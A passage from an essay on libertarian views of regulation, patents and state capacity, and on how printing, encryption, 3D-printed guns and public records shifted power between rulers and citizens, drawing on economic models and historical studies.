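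The economist Sam Peltzman makes a milder argument that is easier to defend. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he argues that even rules that improve safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies can pay to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks closed after the American banking reforms of 2010. This can happen even if every official is honest. A licence application that costs $50 million is 0.05 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $100 billion, but a new firm may be unable to afford it. Large firms therefore have a reason to support strict rules alongside people who sincerely worry about safety. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both bootleggers and Baptists gain when the law bans alcohol sales on Sundays.

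Officials also have their own interests. One who approves a harmful drug may face a public inquiry, while one who delays a good drug rarely hears from the people it would have saved. This makes officials too cautious about ordinary products, though the public may want that much caution when a single wrong approval could kill millions. A regulator controlled by its industry creates a different problem. It may keep newcomers out in the name of safety but be lenient with established firms, which leaves the public with a monopoly and no safer products.

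### The cypherpunks on tools and laws

The cypherpunks wanted to protect liberty without relying on officials. They were programmers and activists who began meeting in California in 1992 to promote encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. At their founding meeting, Timothy May read out *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), which he had written in 1988. In it, he predicted that people would soon be able to trade and make contracts without learning each other's names, which would make it much harder for governments to tax and regulate them. In a 1993 message, May wrote that the state's power might even collapse fairly abruptly.

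May admitted that many of the state's concerns "will be valid", and he expected anonymous markets in stolen material, national secrets and even assassinations. He replied only that none of this would stop encryption from spreading. That forecast doesn't justify the change, so a reader who believed it could still want governments to delay the change for as long as possible.

Eric Hughes (1993), another founder, made a more practical argument in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. He argued that neither governments nor corporations would grant people privacy out of kindness, so people had to build it themselves. "Cypherpunks write code," he wrote. They gave their programs away worldwide, because nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. A program also works across borders, whereas a legal right to privacy depends on the government it restrains, and a later government can repeal it.

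But encryption cannot protect someone whom the police can jail for using it or force to reveal a password, so citizens still need laws against both. Hughes recognised part of this problem, writing that privacy needs a social contract and extends only as far as other people cooperate. The permanence he valued also has a drawback, because nobody can recall a program that turns out badly the way a legislature can repeal a law.

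### Patents and copyright

May hoped that encryption would become the "wire clippers" that cut the fences around intellectual property. Other libertarians consider intellectual property legitimate. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, in her essay *Patents and Copyrights* (1964), treated a person's right to the product of his mind as the basis of all property. She held that someone who copies an invention without permission takes what another person created. She thought patents should cover inventions, not facts of nature, and should expire so that later generations would not live on unearned income.

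Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian patent lawyer, rejects this in *Against Intellectual Property* (2001). He argues that property rights exist to prevent conflict over scarce things, and that ideas, like the flame of Jefferson's candle, are not scarce. Someone who holds a patent on a plough can stop a farmer from making one out of his own wood and iron, which gives the patent holder partial control over the farmer's property. Jefferson thought society could grant inventors a monopoly if it found one useful, but Kinsella thinks any such grant violates other people's rights.

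Independent invention is a hard case for Rand. If two people separately invent the same machine, patent law rewards one and can forbid the other to use his own work. Rand accepted this, replying that the loser might have been first but was not. But if creating something gives a person the right to it, the loser should have that right too.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, whom libertarian opponents of patents often cite, oppose patents because of their effects. In *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) they claim that inventors can usually earn enough from being first, because rivals need time and money to copy an invention, and that patents slow down later inventors improving on the original. Their argument is least convincing for medicines, which are expensive to test and cheap to copy. Boldrin and Levine suggest paying for clinical trials with public money, which many libertarians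 would dislike as much as patents.

Friedman took a position between these. He saw a strong initial case for patents as a reward for inventors, but noted that firms used trivial or doubtful patents to maintain collusion. He favoured a term much shorter than the seventeen years then in force, but called this a casual judgment that deserved little confidence.

### Secrecy and the right to publish

Libertarians who disagree about patents mostly agree that companies may keep trade secrets. A company that locks a recipe in a safe and hires only people who promise not to reveal it is using its own property and voluntary contracts. Hughes made a similar allowance for individuals when he defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively. Most libertarians therefore defend a chemist's right to publish her own discovery but oppose forcing her to.

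Libertarians disagree about whom a promise of secrecy binds. The economist Murray Rothbard thought that a seller could protect an invention by making buyers agree not to copy it. Kinsella answers that such an agreement binds only the people who made it. By his reasoning, a company could sue an employee who leaked its recipe, but not a rival who read the recipe in a newspaper.

Because libertarians protect secrecy, the openness they favour can still leave one firm with exclusive access to a technology. If a firm keeps a powerful program on its own servers and sells only the results, abolishing every patent and copyright would not help rivals who cannot work out how the program operates. An anti-monopolist could ask a court to make the firm share it. Most libertarians would oppose this and rely on competitors to invent something as good. That works if competitors can catch up, but not if the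 secret gives the firm a lead that keeps growing. Many libertarians are less tolerant of government secrets, because taxpayers had no choice about paying for them.

### State capacity libertarianism

In January 2020 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, proposed "state capacity libertarianism". State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Isegoria's *A strong state is distinct from a very large or tyrannical state* (2020) reproduces most of his eleven propositions. Cowen argued that markets need a strong state to maintain them, and that such a state need not be large or tyrannical. He blamed many American failures on excessive regulation, but many others on the government's inability to deal with problems such as climate change and traffic congestion. His list did not cover dangerous technologies, but the same reasoning suggests that a capable state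 could police a few of them closely and leave the rest open.

Hammond (2020), in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, supported him, arguing that libertarians who try to keep the state inefficient end up helping strongmen. Voters who see a government fail may prefer a leader who promises to ignore its rules.

The law professor Ilya Somin objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tyler Cowen on "State Capacity Libertarianism" II* that Cowen had not defined capacity or explained how to measure it. Rich countries may have capable governments because they are rich, rather than the reverse. A more capable government is also better able to do evil. Somin added that many urgent reforms need no new capacity, since a government that can wage a war on drugs can easily scale it back by 10 or 20 percent. This last point applies to harms the government causes, but is little help against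 a private group building a weapon.

Other critics doubted that state capacity would stay within its intended limits. David Henderson, writing for the Hoover Institution, warned that later leaders can easily draw on the latent power of a highly capable state. The Mises Institute's *Thoughts on Tyler Cowen's "State Capacity Libertarianism"* called skilled technocratic government a pipe dream with no political constituency, and argued that the real question is still "who decides?" The economist Arnold Kling suggested in *Should libertarians heart state capacity?* that private coalitions can make rules too. But a coalition of firms that decides who may use a technology is also a gatekeeper, and its members may want to exclude competitors.

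Cowen acknowledged that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, and gave Japan and Germany in earlier periods as examples. In a later interview with The UnPopulist, he named the quick integration of AI into government as one of the two big state capacity issues of the moment. If AI makes a government much more capable within a few years, that would be the kind of rapid increase he warned about.

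## What kinds of technology weaken rulers when they spread, and what kinds strengthen them?

Cowen worries that AI could make governments much stronger, while May expected encryption to make them much weaker. Both could be right, because technologies differ in what they cost and in what else people need to use them. Several writers have tried to work out which of these differences matter for power.

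### Orwell on cheap and expensive weapons

The best-known rule comes from George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, which the socialist weekly *Tribune* published in October 1945. Orwell thought that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited the flintlock musket, which people could make almost anywhere, with making the American and French revolutions possible. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it," a condition that people who repeat the rule often leave out.

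Orwell noted that only three or four countries had the industry to build atomic weapons, although before Hiroshima many people had expected that almost anyone would be able to make them. He predicted that two or three super-states would own the bomb, tacitly agree not to use it on each other, and threaten people who could not retaliate. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later explored the first possibility.

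Orwell was a democratic socialist, but libertarians now cite him. In the Libertarian Institute's *George Orwell's Case Against the Atomic Bomb* (2025), James Rushmore calls Orwell's argument "decidedly libertarian" and extends it to mass surveillance and AI. Rushmore argues that the more complicated a technology is, the harder it is for an individual to reproduce and the more it helps the state. But billions of people own mobile phones, and hardly any of them could build one. A phone's complexity matters less to its owner than whether the manufacturer or the government can switch it off. *Weapons and Freedom* (Saint-Andre, 2004) summarises the historian Carroll Quigley's theory that freedom depends on whether the most advanced weapons are available to everyone or only to an elite, which is a better test than what a weapon costs.

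Orwell was wrong to think the atomic bomb had made the prospects of colonised peoples more hopeless. Most of the European empires broke up within thirty years, and North Vietnam outlasted a nuclear power in a war fought with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons give a government little control over people it is unwilling to use them against.

The rule better explains how governments treat their own subjects. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) recorded when each independent country acquired 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, including machine guns, tanks and combat helicopters. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, they report that among autocracies with the same income per person, those with more advanced arms than the median were only half as likely to become democracies. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*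 says the yearly chance of becoming a democracy differs by about 1.3 percentage points between the best-armed and worst-armed autocracies. If that yearly chance fell from 2.3 percent to 1 percent, for example, the chance of a transition within thirty years would fall from about 50 percent to 26 percent.

Rulers who fear a revolt may buy more weapons, which could produce a correlation even if the weapons made no difference. As further evidence that the weapons matter, Hariri and Wingender found that resistance to a regime made democracy more likely only in countries whose weapons were not ahead of their economic development.

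Their explanation differs from Orwell's in two ways. First, although a tank costs far more than a musket, modern weapons do more damage per dollar and per soldier, so a small loyal force can hold off a large crowd. Second, muskets worked best when large armies fired them in volleys, so kings had to offer something, such as representation, in return for taxes and conscripts. A ruler with tanks and aircraft needs fewer soldiers and has less reason to bargain. Cheap weapons may therefore have helped ordinary people partly because rulers needed so many people to carry them.

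When a technology spreads to governments but not to their citizens, it can make power more equal between states and less equal within them. Advanced weapons spread quickly from Western Europe and the United States to other governments, which reduced the lead of the countries that had invented them. But the weapons did not spread to the citizens of those other countries, whose governments became harder to resist.

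### Dourado's model of looting

In his dissertation *Metapolitical Explorations* (2016), which Cowen supervised, the economist Eli Dourado tried to explain how technology limits what a government can take. He adapted a model by the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues in *Warfare* that the type of state depends partly on whether military technology favours looters or producers.

In Dourado's version, two parties each divide their time between producing and looting the other. Three quantities determine how much a party can loot:

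- λ is the share of its time that it spends looting, from 0 to 1.
- ω is the share of output that its owner can shelter, so that nobody can take it.
- θ describes the technology of looting, and shows which party is better at it.

If the other party produces *Y*, the first party's loot is λᶿ(1 − ω)*Y*. The other party's loot follows the same formula with the exponent 1/θ. If θ is 0.5, the first party can take about 32 percent of the other's unsheltered output by spending a tenth of its time looting. The other party's exponent is then 2, so it gets only 1 percent for the same share of its time.

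When θ equals 1, the parties are equally good at looting, and each either produces or loots, whichever gets it more. If both can produce 100 and ω is 0.2, either could loot only 80, so both work. But if one of them can produce only 50, it does better by looting 80 from the other. Raising ω to 0.6 reduces the available loot to 40, and the poorer party goes back to work. The richer party never loots when θ equals 1.

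When θ is below 1, the first party is the better looter, and it always does some looting because the first few minutes are so profitable. If each party could produce 100, θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.2, the first party does best by looting for 16 percent of its time. It takes 32 from the other party and ends up with 116, while the other party is left with 68. If ω rises to 0.6, the first party loots for only 4 percent of its time and takes 8.

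When θ is above 1, the second party is the better looter. Whichever party has the advantage, the amount looted falls as ω rises but never reaches zero in a single round. If the parties meet repeatedly, they can cooperate because each can punish the other later.

Dourado treats the amount looted as a measure of the size of government because he sees government as an organised way of taking things. He says that firearms might equalise the strong and the weak, which in the model means moving θ towards 1. This may not bring peace, as the example of the poorer looter shows. Even if spreading weapons evenly stops a ruler from plundering his subjects, poor people can still have a reason to rob rich ones. A better way of sheltering output protects people from both rulers and robbers.

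Dourado says his model measures a government's ability to take resources, regardless of whether it spends them on schools or on the ruler's relatives. A government that does a lot of "looting" may therefore be a democracy whose voters want generous pensions and can remove their leaders. Power may be less concentrated there than in a poor dictatorship that collects little tax.

### Technologies that raise output and technologies that resist seizure

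Dourado uses the model to distinguish "technologies of control", which shift power towards large or coordinated groups, especially states, from "technologies of resistance", which shift it towards individuals. He thinks technologies of control usually produce more, since otherwise nobody would choose a centralised method over a decentralised one. People who use a technology of resistance give up some output to make the rest harder to seize.

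A steelworks, for example, produces a great deal, but its owner cannot hide it or move it abroad when taxes rise. A programmer may produce less but can take a laptop across a border. Dourado follows Cowen in attributing much of the growth of government in the twentieth century to technology like the steelworks. US federal spending rose from about 2 percent of national output to nearly a quarter as railways, telephones and large factories made people and firms easier to tax and regulate.

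Removing intermediaries can also make a technology harder to control. The American government enforces its money-laundering rules through banks because banks are easier to supervise than 300 million people. If people send electronic cash directly to each other, the government has no bank to instruct. Email is similarly harder to control than Facebook messages, because anybody can set up an email server that works with all the others, while a government that wants to control Facebook messages has only one company to deal with.

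Dourado's account of open-source software, which volunteers write and anyone may copy, is the part most directly about openness. If a firm develops a program for profit, the government can fine the firm or seize its earnings. When scattered volunteers develop it and give the benefits away, there is little to seize. Dourado notes that people have often used open-source development for legally doubtful projects, such as encryption software when the United States restricted its export.

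However, his claim that resistance reduces output is too general. Encryption makes messages harder for a government to read, but it also increases trade by letting shops take card payments online. Cheap solar panels can make a household richer and less dependent on a state electricity company. People may also adopt a centralised method because a government subsidises it or forces them to, even if it produces less.

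Dourado expects the two kinds of technology to alternate. When governments take a lot, inventors have more reason to develop ways of avoiding them. When governments take little, inventors concentrate on raising output, and their inventions later make it easier for governments to take more. This correction fails in a dictatorship that imports its technology from freer countries, because its people's discontent has little influence on what foreigners invent. Hariri and Wingender found that weapons similarly reached poor countries well before the wealth that had accompanied them in Europe.

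### Did the internet make governments smaller?

Dourado tested his theory on the internet, which many people had expected to weaken the state. Between 1990 and 2013, as the internet spread, central government revenue rose from 22.3 to 25.3 percent of world output, and spending rose from 25.0 to 28.7 percent. Something else might have made governments grow while the internet held them back, so he also compared countries.

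He used about 2,400 yearly observations covering 137 to 166 countries. He asked whether government changed differently in countries where internet use grew faster, after allowing for income per person, lasting differences between countries, and whatever affected every country in a given year. The table gives his estimates of what would happen if internet use rose from none of the population to all of it.

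| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Fraser Institute's index of economic freedom, on a ten-point scale | 0.08 points higher |
| Central government tax revenue | 1.1 percent of GDP lower |
| Central government total revenue, without grants | 1.7 percent of GDP lower |
| Central government deficit | 1.4 percent of GDP larger |

All four estimates are in the direction Dourado predicted, but none is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval calculated from his tax revenue figures runs from a fall of about 5 percent of GDP to a rise of nearly 3 percent. The test is strong evidence against the hope that the internet would quickly leave governments severely short of money, but it cannot distinguish a modest reduction from no effect or a small increase.

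The method also removes any effect the internet had on every country at once. If online trade made taxes harder to collect everywhere in 2005, even in countries with few users, the comparison would not show it. Governments that already intended to tax less may also have done more to encourage internet use, which could create a correlation even if internet use didn't affect taxes.

Dourado acknowledges that his figures leave out local government and that revenue may be a poor measure of power. For example, the internet could have made it much easier for a government to find its critics while its revenue stayed the same. He also notes that Bitcoin and similar tools did not exist for most of the period, and that the internet has helped governments with surveillance, censorship and propaganda. His test treats all of these uses as one technology, so strong effects in opposite directions could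 cancel out.

### Brin and Schneier on equal information

Some writers have hoped that letting everyone use surveillance would turn it against rulers. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin imagined two cities with cameras on every lamppost. In one, only the police can view the cameras. In the other, any citizen can view any of them, including those inside police headquarters. Street crime has nearly vanished from both, but in the second an officer arresting a teenage shoplifter takes great care because she knows how many people may be watching.

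Brin, a science-fiction writer, argued that people would soon have to choose between these cities. Cameras were becoming smaller and cheaper, and he thought the rich and powerful would have them even if they were illegal. Privacy laws would therefore keep cameras from ordinary people but not from the people they most needed to watch. He valued privacy, but he considered accountability more basic, because free citizens can demand some privacy for themselves.

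The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that giving people the same information does not make them equally powerful. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier compared a person's existing power to an exponent, because the more power people have, the more they gain from new information. He concluded that forcing governments to be open generally reduces the difference in power, while forcing ordinary people to be open increases it.

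Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replied that secrecy benefits elites even more than information does. Citizens can also pool their power. A person who learns that a factory is polluting a river may be helpless alone, but an environmental group can hire a scientist and a lawyer. His sharpest objection was to Schneier's rule that openness should apply only to the powerful. Somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and Brin expected elites to control that decision and exploit the exceptions.

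Schneier gave an example that supports both sides. Erik Crespo, aged seventeen, secretly used an MP3 player to record a New York detective questioning him about a shooting. The detective had denied under oath that the questioning took place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective was indicted for perjury. A cheap device had given a suspect power over a policeman, as Brin would expect, but it did so because a court was willing to hear the recording and could punish the detective. In a country where the police control the courts, the same recording might only have brought Crespo more trouble.

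The disagreement is therefore largely about institutions. Brin is more persuasive where independent courts, newspapers and associations can act on what citizens discover, and Schneier is more persuasive where they cannot. Neither offered systematic evidence. Brin wrote that when police arrested people who had recorded them, judges threw out the arrests "every time", but he gave no count of cases.

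### Multiplying or replacing what people already have

People often confuse technology that multiplies everyone's existing power with technology that gives everyone the same additional amount. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of power and a dissident has 1. If a technology that becomes open to both doubles their power, the ruler has 200 and the dissident has 2. The ruler is still 100 times as powerful, and the gap between them has grown from 99 to 198. If the technology instead gives each of them 50 more units, the ruler has 150 and the dissident has 51. The gap is still 99, but the ruler is now only about three times as powerful.

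Whether the ratio or the gap matters depends on how conflict works. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) compared two formulas for a contestant's chance of winning. In the simplest ratio formula, a contestant's chance equals its share of the resources both sides commit. In his gap formula, the weaker side's chance is 1/(1 + *e*^(*kd*)), where *d* is the gap and *k* measures how much a given gap matters. The table below applies both formulas to the example, assuming that both parties commit everything they have and that *k* is 0.02, one of the values Hirshleifer used.

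| | Ruler | Dissident | Ratio | Gap | Dissident's chance, ratio formula | Dissident's chance, gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 1% | 12% |
| Technology doubles what each has | 200 | 2 | 100 | 198 | 1% | 2% |
| Technology adds 50 to each | 150 | 51 | 2.9 | 99 | 25% | 12% |

Doubling never helps the dissident, and under the gap formula it hurts him badly. Adding equal amounts helps him greatly under the ratio formula but makes no difference under the gap formula. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields on which both sides are well informed. The gap formula suits conflicts in which the weaker side has places to hide and the stronger side gets tired or distracted. Technology may therefore also help a dissident by giving him a safe hiding place, perhaps through encrypted messages, which could change the kind of contest he is in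 without adding to his resources.

Rulers and dissidents also rarely commit everything they have. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contestants often gain on richer ones because they have reason to spend a larger share of their resources on fighting. The richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough. A dictator with many other concerns may therefore be less secure than his total resources suggest, unless one victory would crush his opponents for good.

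Whether a technology strengthens or weakens rulers as it spreads depends largely on whether it multiplies the resources people already have or replaces them. Free face-recognition software multiplies them, so it is worth most to whoever already has the complementary assets, such as cameras and files. A shopkeeper can run it on one camera, while a police force can run it on 100,000 and compare the results with its files. Encryption mostly replaces existing resources. A student with little besides a phone or a computer can send a message that can be as hard to read as a minister's, and no longer needs a trusted courier.

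Schneier's exponent would be worse for the weak than a multiplier. Suppose the value of information is its quantity raised to an exponent equal to its holder's power. Two units are then worth 2 to someone with power 1 and 8 to someone with power 3. If both parties' information doubles to four units, it is worth 4 to the weaker party and 64 to the stronger, whose advantage rises from four times to sixteen times. But Schneier meant the exponent as an aid to thinking and did not measure it.

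Dourado's discussion of secret communication shows why people can disagree about the same tool. He argues that secure messaging makes governments and their opponents more equal if it improves their ability to coordinate by the same amount, because officials could already meet in guarded buildings. This is the case of adding 50 to each. But he recognises that the gain may depend on a group's size. An intelligence agency with thousands of officers abroad might gain far more from secure messaging than a dissident with six friends.

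The balance can also change over time, so looking only at a technology's early effects on rulers can be misleading. Five years after his exchange with Brin, Schneier argued in *The Battle for Power on the Internet* that technology magnifies power in general, but that the weak adopt it sooner and the strong use it more effectively. Dissidents and criminals can try new tools without a committee's approval. The internet also gave them their first affordable way to coordinate large numbers of people. Governments could already do this, so the internet brought them only incremental improvements, but they had much more power to magnify once they learned to use it. Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organise, and the Syrian government then used it to find out whom to arrest.

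## Who gained when printing, encryption, printed guns and public records spread?

Printing followed much the same course that Schneier describes for the internet, but over a century instead of a few years. Protestant rebels used it to great effect early on, and rulers then learned to use and control it. Enough books, pamphlets and city records survive for economists to measure some of the results.

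### Printing

Johann Gutenberg built the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked abuses in the Catholic Church, and by 1520 his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. Historians have long disagreed about whether the Reformation needed the press. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not.

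Rubin found that cities with a printing press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600, after allowing for differences such as city size and whether the city was a bishop's seat. He found no clear difference in 1530, when he had expected the largest one. Without these adjustments, cities with a press were less likely to become Protestant, but printers tended to settle in large cities and bishops' seats, which were more likely to stay Catholic, and the Church was one of their best early customers.

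Rubin suspected that something he could not measure, such as literacy before printing, was hiding the effect, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate it. Gutenberg's associates kept their method of casting metal type secret, so presses spread outwards from Mainz, and a nearby city was more likely to have one whatever its citizens believed. Using only the differences in printing that distance explains, Rubin estimated that a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600.

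These estimates are right only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone. Rubin made this assumption more plausible by controlling for distance from Wittenberg and Zurich, where the two main Protestant movements began, but nobody can test it completely. A second statistical method gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was negative but not statistically significant. The large estimates apply mostly to smaller towns, since a big city would probably have had a press whatever its distance from Mainz.

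The number of printers mattered too. Dittmar and Seabold's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) used the wording of more than 108,000 publications from German-speaking Europe to distinguish Protestant works from Catholic ones. Each additional printing firm in a city just before the Reformation was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content. The difference was greatest between cities with one printer or none and cities with two or three.

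A lively city might attract both printers and Protestants, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at cities where a master printer happened to die, which changed competition for reasons unrelated to religion. The results still held. They think a city's only printer usually depended on the council for official work and did not want to offend it, while a second printer had less to lose. Competition strongly predicted whether cities under a feudal lord passed laws to reform the church, poor relief and schools, but the relationship was fairly weak in self-governing cities. This is good evidence for Milton's view that leaving printing to a few people is dangerous.

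However, princes may have gained the most. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, collected records of construction in more than 2,000 German towns and of university graduates' careers. They found that secular lords took enormous wealth from closed monasteries, especially in Protestant areas. Builders shifted from churches to palaces and administrative offices, and graduates of Protestant universities increasingly became officials. Rulers had previously given the Church land, tax exemptions and a share of power in return for making their rule legitimate. Protestant preachers offered them legitimacy in exchange for less.

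Townspeople gained in some places. Dittmar and Meisenzahl found in *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development* that Protestant cities grew no faster than others unless they had also passed laws to provide public services. Only about half of them passed such laws, generally after citizens organised to demand it. Peasants did much worse. When they rebelled in 1524 and 1525, printers reissued their demands across Germany, but Luther turned against them and the princes' armies killed tens of thousands.

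Rulers also learned to control printing. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain began requiring permits to print or import books in 1502. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) compared authors on Catholic lists of forbidden books with other authors, before and after each list appeared. After the University of Paris issued its list in 1544, the number of books by forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to books by other authors. But *The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2022) reports that printers farther from the issuing city complied less, and that German cities that defied the lists attracted more of the country's well-known thinkers.

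Printers often wanted this control. McLeod's *Licensing Loyalty* describes French printers who relentlessly warned the royal government that their commercial rivals threatened monarchy and morality. Magistrates also learned from the *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook for prosecuting witches first printed in 1487, to treat witchcraft as an organised conspiracy and to relax the usual rules of evidence. The historians Lamal, Cumby and Helmers conclude in *Print and Power in Early Modern Europe* (2021) that authorities could use print as easily as their challengers could.

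### Encryption

Encryption came closer to giving weak people a tool that powerful people could not take away. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it abroad. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters published the program's code as a book, which they could lawfully export, and readers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

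In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could obtain both halves. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government soon gave up on it.

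Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told senators in 1997 that letting people use strong encryption without giving the government a key would devastate the ability of police to fight crime and prevent terrorism. A committee of the National Research Council, an independent body that advises the government, had concluded a year earlier that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, partly because it would protect businesses from criminals and spies. The government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000.

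American courts publish a yearly Wiretap Report, a partial test of Freeh's prediction because it records how often police with a court-approved wiretap encountered encryption. *Warranted Wiretapping*, by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, describes encryption as effectively a non-issue as late as 2010. In 2013, the courts reported for the first time that encryption had defeated a wiretap, according to Boing Boing (2013). In 2015, police still encountered it in only 7 state wiretaps and 6 of 1,403 federal ones. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) contrasted these figures with the Obama administration's warnings.

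The figures then rose sharply. The table combines the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* with earlier reports.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 2,406 | 478 | 20% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 22% |
| 2024 | about 2,300 | 608 | about 26% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% |

In 2025, police encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not break it in 486 of them. Those 525 were about 30 percent of the year's wiretaps, but the true share is probably higher because prosecutors had not filed reports on 329 wiretaps. Excluding those, the share is about 37 percent.

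Freeh was therefore wrong for about twenty years and then partly right. The cypherpunks had given strong encryption away since the early 1990s, but police rarely encountered it until companies such as Apple and WhatsApp switched it on for everyone. Most people will not install a special program, so large firms spread encryption far more widely than volunteers had. But governments can put pressure on these firms. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for stored data from British customers after the government ordered it to provide access.

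Police say the reports understate the problem. Investigators may not seek a wiretap if they know that a suspect uses an encrypted service, and the reports do not cover phones that police have seized but cannot unlock. But officials have measured these problems badly. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, who admitted to "a really bad job collecting empirical data." In 2018 the FBI conceded that it had greatly overstated the number of locked phones it could not search. It had claimed nearly 7,800 for one year, but press reports put the correct number between 1,000 and 2,000.

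The reports also do not show how many cases failed because of encryption. Police may get the evidence from an informant, phone records or an unencrypted call on the same wiretap. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3 percent more than the year before, although judges had authorised 24 percent fewer wiretaps. This is weak evidence that police were coping with encryption, since one Florida circuit accounted for 869 of the arrests. Police have also exploited criminals' trust in encryption. The FBI secretly ran Anom, which sold encrypted phones to criminals, and police around the world made more than 800 arrests in 2021 after reading their messages.

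The Wiretap Reports show that encryption has somewhat reduced the police's ability to listen in, but nobody keeps a comparable yearly count of the people it protects. Court statistics leave out the journalist whose source stays hidden and the shopper whose card number isn't stolen, so the reports can't show whether the public is better or worse off.

### Printed guns

Cody Wilson, a Texas law student, wanted to do for firearms what Zimmermann had done for encryption. In May 2013 his group, Defense Distributed, published files for a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson to take the files down, saying he might have broken weapons export rules. By then, copies had spread to other websites.

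Wilson's group sued in 2015, arguing that the government was suppressing speech. It lost its early requests for a court order, but in 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let it publish. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. In 2020 the federal government tried to transfer control of such files to the Commerce Department, but the Seattle court blocked that too. An appeals court lifted the block in 2021, and the Commerce Department then took over. Its rules still required a licence to post many of the files online. The files remained easy to find throughout, so the lawsuits had more effect on who could lawfully publish them than on who could get them.

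The best case for Wilson's idea comes from Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021. Civilians who took up arms against it had few weapons, and some made guns with printed parts. According to journalists who interviewed fighters, they used these guns in ambushes and to guard camps until they captured or bought conventional rifles. The printed guns seem to have been useful for a short time, when the fighters had almost nothing else. The resistance made its largest gains in late 2023, in offensives led by ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades and had conventional weapons and drones. The junta still had jets and artillery, which printed guns could not counter.

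Criminals have used printed guns too. In October 2019 a far-right gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons, some of which had printed parts. Several of the weapons malfunctioned and he failed to get through the synagogue's door, but he killed two people nearby. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, and police said that the suspect they arrested was carrying a partly printed pistol. But a determined killer may not need a printer. In 2022 a gunman killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun that was not made from Wilson's files.

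Printed guns are still a small part of the privately made firearms that police recover, but their number is growing quickly. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, asked police in 20 American cities how many printed guns they had recovered. The total was about 30 in 2020 and about 325 in 2024. People worried about printed guns often cite much larger figures from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which cover all "privately made firearms". These guns usually have no serial number and are therefore hard to trace, and most come from commercial kits. Police recovered and traced 1,629 suspected examples in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, though part of this increase reflects better reporting.

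In the United States, where most adults can legally buy a better gun, printing guns mainly helps people whom the law bars from owning one. In countries with strict gun laws, it offers more to everyone, including criminals and rebels. It has not given any of these people the means to defeat a modern army.

### Public records

When a government opens its records, people can get them without special equipment, but they may need money and skill to profit from them. The southern Indian state of Karnataka computerised about 20 million land records around 2001, in a project called Bhoomi. Farmers had depended on some 9,000 village accountants, who kept the paper records and often demanded bribes. Afterwards, anyone could buy a printed copy at a government kiosk for a small fee.

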